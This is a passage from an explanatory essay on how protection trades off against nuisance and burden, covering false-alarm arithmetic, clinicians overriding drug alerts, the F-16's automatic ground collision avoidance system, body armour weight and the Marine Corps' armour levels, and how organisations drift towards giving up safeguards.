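| Alarms per 100,000 events | 5,094 | 180 |
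| Alarms that are correct | 2% | 44% |
| Alarms that people heed (assumed) | 10% | 90% |
| Dangerous events stopped | 10% | 72% |

The sensitive detector would stop more dangers than the quiet one only if people heeded more than 73% of its alarms. If each response took a minute, that would take about 62 hours per 100,000 events, compared with less than three hours for the quiet detector. The same arithmetic applies to a cockpit warning, a hospital monitor or an AI agent's request for approval.

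The calculation assumes that people respond to real and false alarms at the same rate. If a nurse can tell at a glance that a sensor has come loose, she can ignore most alarms and still respond to most real emergencies, so the sensitive detector may be the better choice. That detector does worst when checking an alarm takes nearly as much effort as acting on it.

### Habituation and the cry-wolf effect

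People stop responding to alarms for at least two reasons. Habituation is the decline in attention to a signal that is repeated and nearly always harmless. In the cry-wolf effect, people notice the alarm but expect it to be false because earlier ones were. Changing an alarm's sound or appearance may help with habituation, since people notice what is new. It does little about the cry-wolf effect, because people soon learn to distrust a new sound if 98% of its alarms are false.

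In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton had participants work on a task while alarms of differing reliability interrupted them. About 90% of participants matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true. If a quarter of the alarms were true, they would respond to about a quarter of them. Most of the others responded to all the alarms or to none.

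If people behaved this way with the two detectors above, they would heed 2% of the sensitive detector's alarms and 44% of the quiet detector's. The sensitive detector would then stop about 2% of dangers and the quiet one about 36%. Both figures are lower than in the table, but the quiet detector's relative advantage is larger. Laboratory participants risk little by ignoring an alarm, though, so people may respond more often when lives depend on it.

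Clinicians also dismiss many warnings, even when lives may depend on them. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of alerts in prescribing software and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of warnings about matters such as allergies and drug interactions.

Clinicians who override most warnings are not necessarily careless. If only 2% of warnings are correct, someone who overrides every one makes the right decision 98% of the time. The harm comes from overriding the correct 2%, and the override rate doesn't show whether clinicians recognised those. To find out, a hospital has to check how many of the overridden warnings were correct.

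### Use, misuse and disuse

Ignoring an alarm is an example of disuse, which the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley defined in *Humans and Automation* (1997) as rejecting automation or relying on it too little, so that people lose the benefit it could have given them. They distinguished this from misuse, which is over-reliance on automation or use of it for purposes its designers did not intend. By "use" they meant an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off.

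False alarms encourage people to stop using a safeguard. Removing them may persuade people to keep it on, but a long record of success can also encourage misuse by tempting some of them to take more risks. The US Air Force faced both possibilities when it developed a system that takes control of a fighter jet to stop it from hitting the ground.

### Warnings that fighter pilots switched off

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. These crashes, called controlled flight into terrain, account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory article *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). Pilots can lose consciousness in hard turns, which drain blood from the brain.

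Engineers first tried to prevent these crashes with warnings. Amy Burns, who managed the laboratory's collision-avoidance programme, told Air Force Magazine that the F-16 had received six different warning systems, but its accident rate per flight hour had not changed. The warnings often came too early, so pilots got annoyed and ignored them or switched them off.

Early warnings are a particular problem for fighters because their pilots dive towards the ground on purpose, for instance to fire at a target, and a warning that would suit an airliner is a false alarm during such a dive. Ground-proximity warnings have greatly reduced crashes in aviation as a whole, according to *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014), a case study of the engineers who developed the automatic system.

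Warnings also failed for reasons other than annoyance. Niedober and colleagues point out that a warning cannot help a pilot who is unconscious or disoriented, and that even an alert pilot may misunderstand it or fly the wrong escape manoeuvre. Many of these pilots would still have crashed even if the warnings had produced no false alarms. The Air Force therefore needed a system that pilots would leave on and that could fly the aircraft without their help.

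### Putting protection last

The result was the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It takes control when a crash is imminent, pulls the aircraft away from the ground and hands control back to the pilot. Pilots can override it or switch it off. Its designers worked from three requirements in order of priority, as Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, describe:

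1. Do no harm: the system must not endanger the pilot or the aircraft.
2. Do not impede: it must not interfere with the mission.
3. Avoid collisions: it must keep the aircraft from hitting the ground.

Recovering the aircraft is the system's purpose, but it comes last among the design priorities. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues, 2011), a paper by the system's developers, likewise ranks it below preventing nuisance warnings. *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the FAA VAIL Project's guide to building similar systems for other aircraft, explains that pilots will turn off a system that constantly interferes, which leaves them unprotected. Unwanted manoeuvres could also distract or disorient them. The system does nothing when it cannot establish that there is any danger or that acting would improve safety.

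Under the rule for protection in use, a little annoyance can cancel a gain in effectiveness. Auto GCAS's designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of the ground collisions in the historical record. Suppose a more cautious version, which took over earlier, could prevent 99%. If pilots always left the existing version on but switched the more cautious one off on more than about one flight in 100, the more cautious one would protect less (0.98 ÷ 0.99 is just under 0.99). This assumes the danger is the same on every flight. If pilots switched it off mainly for low-level attacks, it would lose its advantage after being switched off on fewer flights.

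### How the system waits

To interfere as little as possible, Auto GCAS has to detect the last moment at which it can still save the aircraft. It does this by repeating a calculation throughout the flight:

1. Satellite navigation and motion sensors establish the aircraft's position over a digital map of the terrain, which the pilot loads before take-off.
2. The computer predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it started its escape manoeuvre now. The manoeuvre is a rapid roll to bring the wings level and a pull-up at 5 g, or five times the normal force of gravity.
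3. It builds a profile of the highest ground ahead, and allows a margin for errors in the map, the sensors and the predicted path.
4. When the predicted escape path is about to touch the profile, the autopilot flies the manoeuvre. Once the aircraft is clear of the ground, the pilot gets control back.

Earlier systems had acted based on height above the ground, which is a poor measure of how much time is left. An aircraft flying at 230 metres per second (about 450 knots) loses roughly 180 metres of height while pulling out of a 30-degree dive at 5 g, and roughly 640 metres from a 60-degree dive. These figures leave out the time needed to roll and to build up the pull. An alarm set at 640 metres would be just in time for the steep dive but about four seconds early for the shallow one.

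Engineers then had to find out how early a recovery could begin without annoying pilots. In flight tests that began in 1997, with Sweden as a partner, pilots flew towards terrain under different conditions and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable continuing. They also rated their anxiety so that the engineers could tell if they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. Niedober and colleagues report that, under all the conditions, pilots regard a recovery as a nuisance if it begins more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the hardest pull-up would still clear the ground.

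The engineers called these 1.5 seconds the nuisance budget. A recovery that starts within the budget will rarely interrupt pilots who know where they are, because those pilots would already have pulled up. At 230 metres per second, the aircraft covers about 345 metres in that time, and all the errors in the map and the predicted path have to fit within that distance. The 1.5 seconds are an upper limit, and Burns said her team designed the system to act with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds left, too late for a pilot to recover unaided.

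The time limit is based on how closely pilots are willing to approach the ground, which an analysis of crashes alone could not have shown. Applying the limit requires a good map and accurate navigation. The version developed in 1984 used a radar altimeter, which measures height above the ground, and covered only a limited range of flight conditions. The F-22 programme later adopted the automatic manoeuvre but triggered it at a preset altitude, without scanning the terrain.

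### What test pilots thought of it

Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 experimental test pilots who had flown with Auto GCAS. The pilots said they trusted it mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also mentioned its reliability in tests and its escape manoeuvre, which resembled what they had learned to do themselves. A cockpit display also helped by letting them anticipate when the system would take over. It shows two arrowheads that move towards each other as a collision approaches.

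Koltai, Ho and colleagues give a fuller account of the same research in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*. They asked pilots to mark on a graph how much they trusted the system relative to how capable they thought it was. The 11 who completed the graph tended to start with too little trust and, with experience, ended close to the ideal line, though still slightly below it. Although fighter pilots are trained to be self-reliant, most were comfortable with a system that does the whole job and then tells the human what it did. A general dislike of automation would therefore not explain why they had switched off earlier warnings.

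The interviews also revealed a risk that pilots would not use Auto GCAS even if it gave fewer false alarms. Some pilots thought it would benefit their colleagues but that they were too good to need it themselves. Rumours added to the risk. Koltai and colleagues heard that the system had failed in a crash, but the aircraft did not have it.

The researchers also worried about misuse. Three of the 15 pilots said that having Auto GCAS would change the way they flew, and one said he had felt more comfortable flying lower because of it. Some feared that pilots would use the arrowheads to judge how close to the ground they could get. Those who tested the system during development generally wanted the arrowheads off by default, while those who tested it for operational use wanted them on.

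If Auto GCAS prevents 98% of ground collisions, more daring flying would cancel the benefit only if it got pilots into 50 times as many situations that would otherwise end in a collision. But if the system fails, a pilot who has learned to fly lower is in more danger than before.

All 15 pilots had helped develop or test the system, and Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the pilots more positive about it. They also note that interviews cannot establish what caused the pilots' trust. *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* surveyed 142 operational F-16 pilots and found that those who considered Auto GCAS easier to use also tended to consider it more useful, although the relationship was only moderate. This sample is broader, but the result concerns pilots' opinions, not how often they left the system on.

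### Getting the Air Force to buy it

The Air Force took 30 years to bring Auto GCAS from the first research into service with F-16 squadrons in September 2014. For much of that time the work was a sideline on a test aircraft, and its US funding ran out in 1996. Pilots told Koltai and colleagues that combat systems often had a higher funding priority than safety systems. Some decision makers also believed that good pilots don't crash. Supporters therefore promoted the system as an improvement in both combat and safety.

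A wider safety campaign also helped Auto GCAS. In 2003 the Secretary of Defense ordered the armed services to halve their accidents. A study in 2005–06 concluded that fighter units could meet the target only with Auto GCAS, because the added warnings had not changed the rate of ground collisions. Although pilots would accept the system, it still had to compete for money with equipment whose benefits commanders could see more easily.

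### The number of pilots saved

The latest official count, in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, is 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, lists 12 F-16s and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*. More than 600 US F-16s carry the system, and the Air Force began to introduce it on the F-35 in 2019. Lockheed Martin has announced that Israel's F-16s will get it too, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The US Navy will also install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

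By 2021 the Air Force Research Laboratory had counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved, with the last confirmed save in July 2020, according to its *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*. Even the manufacturer's count is only two aircraft higher, so most of the saves came early. Pilots may have needed the system less often since then, or the Air Force may have confirmed or published fewer cases. Without flying hours, a count cannot show which explanation is right or give the crash rate.

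The FAA VAIL Project goes further and says that the F-16 has had no ground collision of this kind since the Air Force installed Auto GCAS. At most, this can be true of aircraft on which the system was installed, working and switched on. The U.S. Air Force's *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* describes an F-16 crash in Nevada in April 2018. A Thunderbirds display pilot began a descending half-loop upside down, lost consciousness during it, and hit the ground about a second after he began to move the controls again.

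### The crashes that remain

The first requirement, to do no harm, leaves pilots unprotected when the system lacks reliable data. In May 2023 an F-16 took off into thick cloud in South Korea and partly lost electrical power 11 seconds later. Its main horizon display became unreliable without any failure warning, and the pilot could not reconcile it with the standby instrument. He became disoriented, came out of the cloud too low to recover and ejected safely. U.S. Air Force investigators found that the aircraft's Auto GCAS did not operate because it had registered a fault and the navigation data were missing. The electrical fault that made the pilot's display unreliable had also disabled the system meant to protect him if he became disoriented.

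Putting protection first would not necessarily have saved that aircraft. Without reliable information about which way was up, an automatic pull-up could have flown it into the ground. A separate source of navigation data might have helped, but adding one would change the equipment rather than the priorities. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) quotes a former Taiwanese F-16 instructor who made a similar point after a pilot crashed into the sea that January. Taiwan had not yet installed Auto GCAS on its upgraded F-16s, but the instructor warned against blaming the accident on that, because the system cannot act if the mission computer fails.

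The second requirement, not to impede the pilot, leaves little margin for error. If the map shows a ridge lower than it is, or the aircraft climbs less steeply than predicted, a recovery that starts half a second before the last moment may be too late. An earlier recovery might have cleared the ridge, so these crashes are the most direct result of the ranking. Some of them may be among the 2% of past ground collisions that the designers did not expect to prevent, but that figure does not separate late recoveries from other failures.

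Other crashes still happen for reasons unrelated to the ranking. Auto GCAS does not detect other aircraft, and Air Force Magazine reported that midair collisions caused 24% of F-16 operational losses. The Air Force developed a second system to prevent these collisions. Older F-16s had analogue flight computers that could not run the Auto GCAS software, so they needed new hardware first. Pilots can also switch Auto GCAS off.

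### Does the ranking deserve the credit?

There is a strong case that Auto GCAS itself made most of the saves, because it acts only when a pilot has almost no time left. A system that acted ten seconds early would be credited with saving many pilots who were about to pull up anyway. Still, some of the pilots Auto GCAS rescued might have survived without it. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee in Arizona who blacked out and woke to his instructor shouting "recover". He started to pull up, but the system had already begun its manoeuvre. In December 2025 a Taiwanese pilot without Auto GCAS blacked out at 20,000 feet, woke at 6,000 feet after repeated calls from another pilot, and landed safely.

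It is less clear how much of Auto GCAS's success comes from ranking protection last. The system interrupts less than the old warnings did, but it also flies the aircraft itself. An unconscious pilot needed the automatic manoeuvre, however few false alarms the system gave. The Air Force did not compare Auto GCAS in service with an automatic system that took over earlier, which would have separated the two effects.

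The ranking probably contributed by keeping the system switched on. Pilots had switched off earlier warnings that annoyed them, and test pilots said they trusted this system mainly because it gave no false alarms. But the count of saves cannot show how much the ranking contributed, because it includes only flights on which the system was on. A better test would be to record how often operational pilots switch it off, and whether they do so more often after an unwanted recovery.

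## Body armour and other protection that can be scaled down

Soldiers can leave some pieces of their body armour behind, whereas a pilot can only leave Auto GCAS on or switch it off. In Vietnam, US soldiers seldom wore their vests on patrol, because they were bulky and trapped heat, but troops in fixed positions and convoys did wear them. An army can forbid this kind of choice, overlook it, or make it official by publishing levels of protection and saying who may choose between them. Official levels let a unit carry less without breaking a rule, and its superiors still know what it is wearing.

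### How armour became so heavy

Until the 1990s, most US infantry vests weighed less than ten pounds (4.5 kg). They protected against fragments from shells and grenades, but soldiers needed ceramic plates to stop rifle bullets. In 2003 US Central Command, which ran operations in Iraq and Afghanistan, required the services to issue vests with plates to everyone in its area, according to *Defense Logistics* (2007), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). The services then added shoulder guards and side plates to cover more of the body, and replaced the chest and back plates with heavier ones that could stop armour-piercing bullets. The weight of armour nearly doubled over about 15 years of war, according to *Soldier Protection Today* (2018), by the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS).

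In 2016 the helmet, vest and plates together weighed about 27 pounds (12 kg), according to GAO's *Personal Protective Equipment* (2017). Soldiers' total load averaged 119 pounds and Marines' 117, including weapons, ammunition, food and water. The Army's manual recommended no more than 72 pounds on the march and 48 in a fight.

A soldier with the average load who took off all the armour would still carry 92 pounds, 20 more than the manual's limit for a march. Squad leaders carried about eight pounds of batteries alone. Armour adds to the weight, but an army can also lighten the load without reducing anyone's protection, by resupplying troops more often or giving them vehicles to carry their equipment.

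Heavy loads also injure people. CNAS's *The Soldier's Heavy Load* (2018) reports that injuries to the spine, muscles and joints caused almost a third of medical evacuations from Iraq and Afghanistan between 2004 and 2007, twice as many as combat wounds did. Armour made up only about a quarter of the load, and such injuries have other causes, so these figures don't show how many evacuations lighter armour would have prevented.

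### The argument that lighter armour saves lives

*US soldiers question use of more armor despite Pentagon study* (Lenz, 2006) reports that Second Lieutenant Josh Suthoff, a platoon leader in Iraq, told a reporter that more armour would only increase his chances of getting killed. His view assumes that armour slows and tires soldiers, that slower and more tired soldiers spend longer exposed to enemy fire and react to it less well, and that this causes more deaths than the armour prevents.

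There is strong evidence that body armour and other heavy loads reduce physical performance. In one experiment that CNAS describes, soldiers took 15% longer to complete an obstacle course with a 44-pound load than in uniform alone, and 41% longer with 79 pounds. In another study, men wearing body armour managed 61% fewer pull-ups. Troops carrying 70 pounds could march 15 miles in eight hours, but those carrying 110 pounds covered less than ten. Armour also traps heat, which adds to fatigue in hot countries, though CNAS doesn't quantify this.

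Researchers have also found smaller effects on fighting. Shooters took about 0.1 seconds longer to fire accurately under load. Soldiers in armour of the recommended size took 7 seconds to engage five targets, compared with 6.3 seconds without armour. Under simulated enemy fire, heavy loads slowed soldiers' reactions modestly and left them exposed for longer. A delay of a few tenths of a second could matter in a gunfight, but experiments can't measure how often it does.

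Armour also made it harder to get out of a vehicle that had overturned, caught fire or gone under water. Isegoria's *User error, it turned out, was actually designer error* (2026) excerpts David Epstein's account of the Army's response, from his book *Inside the Box*. A 2007 redesign saved only one pound, but it added a tab that the wearer could pull to make the armour drop off.

The last claim remains untested. CNAS, which favours lighter loads, acknowledges that studies often measure how fast soldiers move but don't connect weight to results in combat. Army researchers hesitate to test people under full combat loads because the tests might injure them. To judge whether armour causes more deaths than it prevents, one also needs to know how many deaths additional armour would prevent.

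### The study of fatal torso wounds

In *Marine Lethal Torso Injuries* (2005), pathologists at the Armed Forces Institute of Pathology tried to find out where armour was failing to protect Marines in Iraq. During the period they studied, from March 2003 to the end of 2004, 315 Marines died of combat injuries. The pathologists examined autopsy reports and photographs for 67 who had died of torso wounds, and recorded where each of 73 fatal wounds began.

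| Where the fatal wound began | Number of wounds |
|---|---|
| Shoulder or upper arm | 10 |
| Side of the chest, below the armpit | 12 |
| Beside the plate | 11 |
| Above the plate | 9 |
| Below the plate | 4 |
| Area a plate would normally cover | 5 |
| Too extensive to classify | 22 |

The pathologists concluded that a change in armour might have affected 46 of these wounds, those in the first five rows of the table. An updated version covered deaths up to June 2005. By then 401 Marines had died, 93 of them from torso wounds, and 74 of those wounds were in places the plates did not protect, according to CBS News' *Pentagon*. Newspapers reported that up to 80% of Marines who died of upper-body wounds could have survived with more armour.

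That percentage is a poor guide to the value of more armour. Plates that work prevent deaths from the hits they stop, so the remaining deaths will mostly come from wounds elsewhere. With perfect plates, every fatal torso wound would have been outside them, however few there were. A more useful figure is the share of all combat deaths that extra armour might have prevented, which was at most 74 out of 401, or 18%. Reaching that figure would have required the armour to stop every one of those bullets and fragments.

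### How much slowing would cancel the benefit?

The two kinds of evidence can be put into one calculation. Suppose that extra armour would prevent a share *e* of deaths if soldiers were hit as often as before, but that its weight increases the number of potentially fatal hits by a fraction *h*. Deaths then change to (1 − *e*) × (1 + *h*) of their former number, so the armour saves lives as long as

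*h* < *e* / (1 − *e*)

If extra armour could have prevented all 74 deaths, its weight would have had to increase potentially fatal hits by about 23% to cancel the benefit. But armour covering the shoulders, sides and everything around the plates would have been very heavy.

The services had a more modest option, a pair of side plates that together weighed about five pounds. In the first version of the study, 23 wounds were on the side of the chest or beside the plate. Stopping all of them would have prevented about 7% of the 315 deaths, but about 8% more hits would have cancelled this benefit. According to the Army manual, every ten extra pounds adds 10–15% to soldiers' time on an obstacle course, so five pounds might add 5–7.5%. If hits rose in proportion to that time, side plates would have saved hardly any lives on balance.

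That assumption strongly favours lighter armour, because moving faster does little for a Marine in a vehicle that hits a bomb. If speed mattered in only half of the deaths, hits in those cases would have to rise by about 16% to cancel the benefit. But side plates would not have stopped all 23 wounds, and if they had stopped half, the limit would be back to about 8%. The pathologists could not narrow this down because they often did not know which weapon had caused a wound. Side plates probably saved lives in Iraq, where bombs were a common danger, but the case for them is weaker on long foot patrols in the mountains.

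Later evidence shows that side plates protect the area they cover, but it doesn't show how often soldiers need them. Carlton, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Penetrating Axilla Injuries and Ceramic Plate Coverage*, searched 786 records from one US special operations unit and found 11 people with wounds to the side of the chest. Only three of them were hit in the area a side plate is meant to cover. The two whose side plate was missing died, and the one who had a side plate survived. The paper also cites a stronger result from an investigation of 11 service members shot in their side plates, which found that no bullet went all the way through.

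Carlton and colleagues write that the pathologists thought side plates would probably have saved 23% of the Marines who died. This looks like a misreading, because 23% (93 of 401) is the share who died of any torso wound.

Soldiers who know the risk may still leave side plates off. Carlton and colleagues cite a medical group in Ukraine which estimated that 60% of its urgent surgical cases had wounds beside the plates that side plates might have reduced. The group said many Ukrainian soldiers went without side plates because of the weight, since trench fighting means constant sprinting, climbing and digging. Surgeons rarely see the soldiers whose plates stopped a bullet, so the 60% overstates how often bullets hit the side, as the 80% figure did in Iraq. But these soldiers had a strong interest in staying alive and still decided the plates were too heavy, which is some evidence that the weight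 hinders movement.

### Removing protection nobody needs

Armour weight is easiest to cut where it protects against a threat that doesn't exist. The U.S. Army's *Heavy body armor result of over-engineering* reports that Brigadier General Peter Fuller, who ran the Army's soldier equipment programme, said the Army had designed its armour to stop a round found on no battlefield in the world. In 2016 the Army began planning to cut the weight of its plates by 20%, about two pounds, by removing excess protection. Researchers told GAO that they could do this without increasing the danger from bullets.

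Two pounds is less than 2% of the average soldier's load. By the Army manual's rule of thumb, removing it would cut the time needed to run an obstacle course by 2 or 3%. That is worth doing if it has no drawbacks, but it would hardly change how a unit moves.

Larger weight reductions require accepting more risk. RAND's *Lightening Body Armor* (2012), a study ordered by Congress, found that the services could realistically cut the weight of body armour by at most about 10% in the short term while keeping overall protection constant. Cutting more than 20% would require difficult choices about how much protection soldiers should have. Sandra Erwin reported that a lighter vest the Army was considering would reduce the weight from 21 pounds to 16.5 and the protected area from 885 square inches to 231. The lighter vest would still have covered the most vital organs, so protection would have fallen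 proportionally less than the protected area.

The Marine Corps has since accepted such a reduction. In 2018 it asked manufacturers for a lighter plate sufficient for most combat environments, according to Kelly (2018). Carlton and colleagues report that the Marines gave up protection against armour-piercing bullets to save weight, and that a 25% cut in armour weight improved results in speed and agility tests by 8%. Whether they needed that protection depends on the enemy's ammunition, which can change faster than an army can replace its plates. The Marines also kept the heavier plate in service, so commanders can go back to it.

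### Better fit

The Army also found a way to make armour hinder soldiers less without lowering its protection. In the target-shooting experiment, soldiers whose armour was smaller than the recommended size were about as fast as soldiers without armour. This suggests that bulk, and not only weight, had slowed soldiers in the recommended size. But a smaller vest may leave vital organs uncovered, so the solution was not simply to hand out smaller sizes.

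The Modular Scalable Vest, which the Army began to issue in 2018, is sized separately for width and length. Its parts are interchangeable, so someone with a short torso and a large belly can combine a small outer vest with medium belly protection. Three of its eight sizes, including a narrow vest with long plates, are based on the measurements of female soldiers. In the old vests, women found that the plates dug into their thighs when they bent down and that they had to pull the vest aside to shoulder a rifle.

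Many men had the same trouble with their rifles. Women make up about 2% of the Army's close-combat force, but a developer named Miller told Epstein that about 20% of the force fit best in the equipment designed for women. Physically fit men often moved from a medium to the narrow size with long plates, which still covered their vital organs. The designers also cut a notch behind the neck to make room for women's hair buns, and the notch helped everyone lift their head when lying down.

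Army News Service reports that the new system weighs about five pounds less than the old vest, and DSIAC's *New Soldier Armor Weighs Less, Offers More Options* reports that its full configuration gives the same protection. The evidence for better fit comes mainly from developers and from soldiers who tried the vest, and it doesn't show whether soldiers now leave off fewer pieces. Still, a vest that fits better with the same protection gives them less reason to leave pieces off, and the Army does not have to weigh extra wounds against extra speed.

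### Numbered levels

*Corps Moves to Reduce Armor Burden* (2009) reports that Marine commanders in Iraq tried in January 2008 to make neck guards, groin protectors, side plates and even helmets optional in some areas. Higher-ranking Army commanders refused because they were not convinced the danger had fallen enough. In Afghanistan, the Marines quietly began letting troops wear light plate carriers instead of the bulkier vest. The following year the Marine Corps introduced official armour levels and let lieutenant colonels, who command battalions of several hundred Marines, choose between them.

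The U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps Policy on the Wear and Purchase of Body Armor* (2025) replaced the earlier rules in May 2025 and keeps four levels of body armour. The weights below are for medium-sized standard plates.

| Level | What Marines wear | What it should stop | Weight of plates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No body armour | Nothing | None |
| 1 | Carrier with soft armour | Pistol bullets and fragments | None |
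| 2 | Level 1 with front and back plates | Rifle bullets and fragments | 11 lb |
| 3 | Level 2 with side plates | The same, over a larger area | 16 lb |

The policy also lets commanders choose the lighter plate where the threat allows. It forbids Marines to remove the soft armour from behind the plates, because this would compromise the protection of the whole system. Commanders can therefore reduce weight only by using combinations that the Marine Corps has approved, which is safer than leaving each Marine to guess which parts matter.

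Marine Corps Systems Command noted that Marines wore the lighter plate carrier in the field more often than the fuller vest. This doesn't show that they would have gone without armour if the carrier had been unavailable. Leaving off protection is harder for them than for construction workers, who could leave their earplugs in a pocket, because a Marine on patrol without required armour is disobeying an order in front of the whole squad. For Marines, the main benefit of official armour levels is probably mobility rather than more time in armour.

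The Marine Corps modelled its body armour levels on the chemical protection levels known as mission-oriented protective posture, or MOPP. At the lower MOPP levels, troops wear a protective suit and carry the rest of the equipment. At the highest, they also wear overboots, a mask and gloves. Full protection traps body heat, so troops have to work more slowly or rest more often. The mask makes it harder to see and speak, and the gloves make fine work clumsy. A unit that wore everything all the time would soon be exhausted, so commanders raise the level as an attack becomes more likely.

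Body armour is harder to add during a mission than chemical protection. Soldiers at a low MOPP level carry their masks and can put them on in seconds when an alarm sounds, so the low level partly postpones the burden of protection. Marines who leave their side plates at the base go without them for the whole patrol, even if someone starts shooting. Their commander therefore has to predict the danger before they leave, and a wrong prediction does more harm than it would with a low MOPP level.

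Combat earplugs let the wearer change the level of protection on the spot. Soldiers need protection from gunfire but also need to hear orders and footsteps, so they have good reason to take out an ordinary earplug, as construction workers do. The Combat Arms earplug had an open position, in which a small filter let quiet sounds through but weakened sudden loud ones, and a closed position that blocked both. The U.S. Marine Corps' 2018 *Marine Corps Policy on the Wear and Purchase of Body Armor* told Marines to choose between the positions according to how much they needed to know what was happening around them.

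Equipment that suits the work must also protect the person using it. Many veterans said that the Combat Arms earplugs had loosened in their ears and let noise damage their hearing, and in 2023 the manufacturer, 3M, agreed to pay about $6 billion to settle their claims without admitting liability. The Marines now issue electronic headsets that block loud noise and amplify quiet sounds. The 2025 policy requires the headsets to be checked at least twice a year and worn seals to be replaced.

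### Who should choose, and who gets the blame

The Marine Corps moved the choice of armour from colonels to lieutenant colonels because colonels were too far from the fighting. Major Tom Wood explained in Stars and Stripes' *Marine Corps changing armor decision process* that the colonels' units were spread out and had different missions, and that asking for a decision was slow. CNAS would move the choice further down, to company commanders, who lead roughly 100 to 200 soldiers and know the ground and the day's task.

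Company commanders are badly placed to judge the benefit of armour. They see soldiers struggling with its weight every day, while a fatal wound beside a plate may never happen in their company. A machinist who has bypassed a guard for years without an accident is in much the same position. Only someone who collects autopsies from the whole war can see the pattern of wounds. Headquarters could sensibly set the levels of armour and publish what is known about wounds, while the commander on the spot chooses the level for each mission.

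The Marine rules partly follow this division, but they also let senior commanders set a minimum. A battalion commander can require more armour than higher headquarters does, but not less. One cautious general can therefore remove every subordinate battalion's discretion to require less, as happened in Iraq in 2008.

Commanders may also hesitate to use their discretion. Marine officials told GAO that commanders might be reluctant to reduce armour because of the risk. Citing only anecdotal evidence, CNAS reports that most commanders do not vary the armour, and attributes this partly to fear of blame. RAND found leaders unwilling to lower armour requirements in case a soldier was killed by a bullet that the armour could no longer stop.

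Suppose lighter armour prevents three deaths in a battalion because its troops move faster, and causes two because bullets hit places that plates would have covered. The commander has saved one life on balance. Investigators can, however, identify the two soldiers who died without plates but not the three who survived because they moved faster. A commander who wants to avoid blame will choose the heavier armour even when more soldiers die as a result.

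The reaction to the pathologists' study gave commanders good reason to worry. In January 2006 the Pentagon faced heavy political criticism, and generals had to explain themselves to the Senate Armed Services Committee, according to ABC News' *Pentagon Rebuts Claims Soldiers' Body Armor Is Lacking* (2006). Some of the criticism was fair. EHS Today's *Pentagon Study Links Fatalities to Body Armor* (2006), citing the *New York Times*, reported that commanders had asked for more armour early in the war and that some troops had bought their own.

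CNAS recommends that the Army delegate the decision clearly, and says that commanders also need the backing of their superiors, including civilian leaders and Congress. That backing must be conditional, or a commander could choose level 1 simply because the troops complain about the heat. After a death, investigators should judge whether the choice was reasonable given what the commander knew at the time. They can do this fairly only if the commander wrote down the reasons before the patrol left.

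## How organisations settle for less protection

A battalion commander who lowers the armour level usually knows the soldiers who will bear the risk, but executives who cut a safeguard may never meet the people they endanger. In large organisations, one group often pays for a safeguard, another decides whether to use it and a third is harmed when it is missing, so nobody has to weigh its full cost against the harm it would prevent.

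### Who pays, who decides and who gets hurt

Suppose a safeguard costs *C* a year and prevents harm worth *H* a year. Someone who bore both would want it whenever *H* was greater than *C*. But suppose the person who decides bears only a fraction *a* of the cost and a fraction *b* of the harm. If that person considers only their own share, they will adopt the safeguard when *b* × *H* is greater than *a* × *C*, or

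*H* / *C* > *a* / *b*

For example, a chemical company could spend $1 million a year on a safeguard that prevents $4 million of harm to its neighbours. If it expects the courts to charge it for only a tenth of that harm, the safeguard saves it only $400,000 in damages, so it refuses to pay for it. It would agree only if the safeguard prevented at least ten times as much harm as it cost.

An organisation can also demand too much protection. When a head office orders a check that takes up other departments' time, it may bear a tenth of the cost but all the blame for an accident. It then has reason to demand checks that cost up to ten times what they save.

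Fines, insurance premiums and lawsuits can correct the first error by increasing *b*, but only if the people who decide know about the harm. In a 2014 Nuclear Secrecy Blog review of Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear weapons accidents, the historian Alex Wellerstein writes that the Sandia National Laboratories engineers responsible for weapon safety were remote from the Air Force staff who handled the weapons. Air Force leaders believed the weapons were safe. Wellerstein writes that the Air Force eventually no longer told the engineers about every accident, so the people who best understood the danger did not know how often accidents happened.

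The formula applies to a single decision, but organisations can also lose protection without anyone deciding to give it up. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and four are especially well known.

### Migration towards the boundary

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen pictured work as movement within a space that has three boundaries. The company goes broke if work crosses the first, the workload exceeds what staff will accept if it crosses the second, and the work becomes unsafe if it crosses the third.

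Managers demand efficiency to avoid economic failure, and staff look for easier ways to do the job to avoid overload. Both pressures tend to move work towards the limit of what is safe. People also vary their methods from day to day, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of gas molecules, so they have many chances to discover what saves money or effort. Safety campaigns counteract these pressures, but only while the campaigns last.

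People may not notice how close they are to the boundary, because hazardous systems usually have several defences. If three independent defences each fail once in 100 times, all three fail together once in a million times. If two departments each stop maintaining a different one, an accident becomes ten thousand times more likely. But the remaining defence still works 99 times out of 100, so each department sees only that its own saving did no harm.

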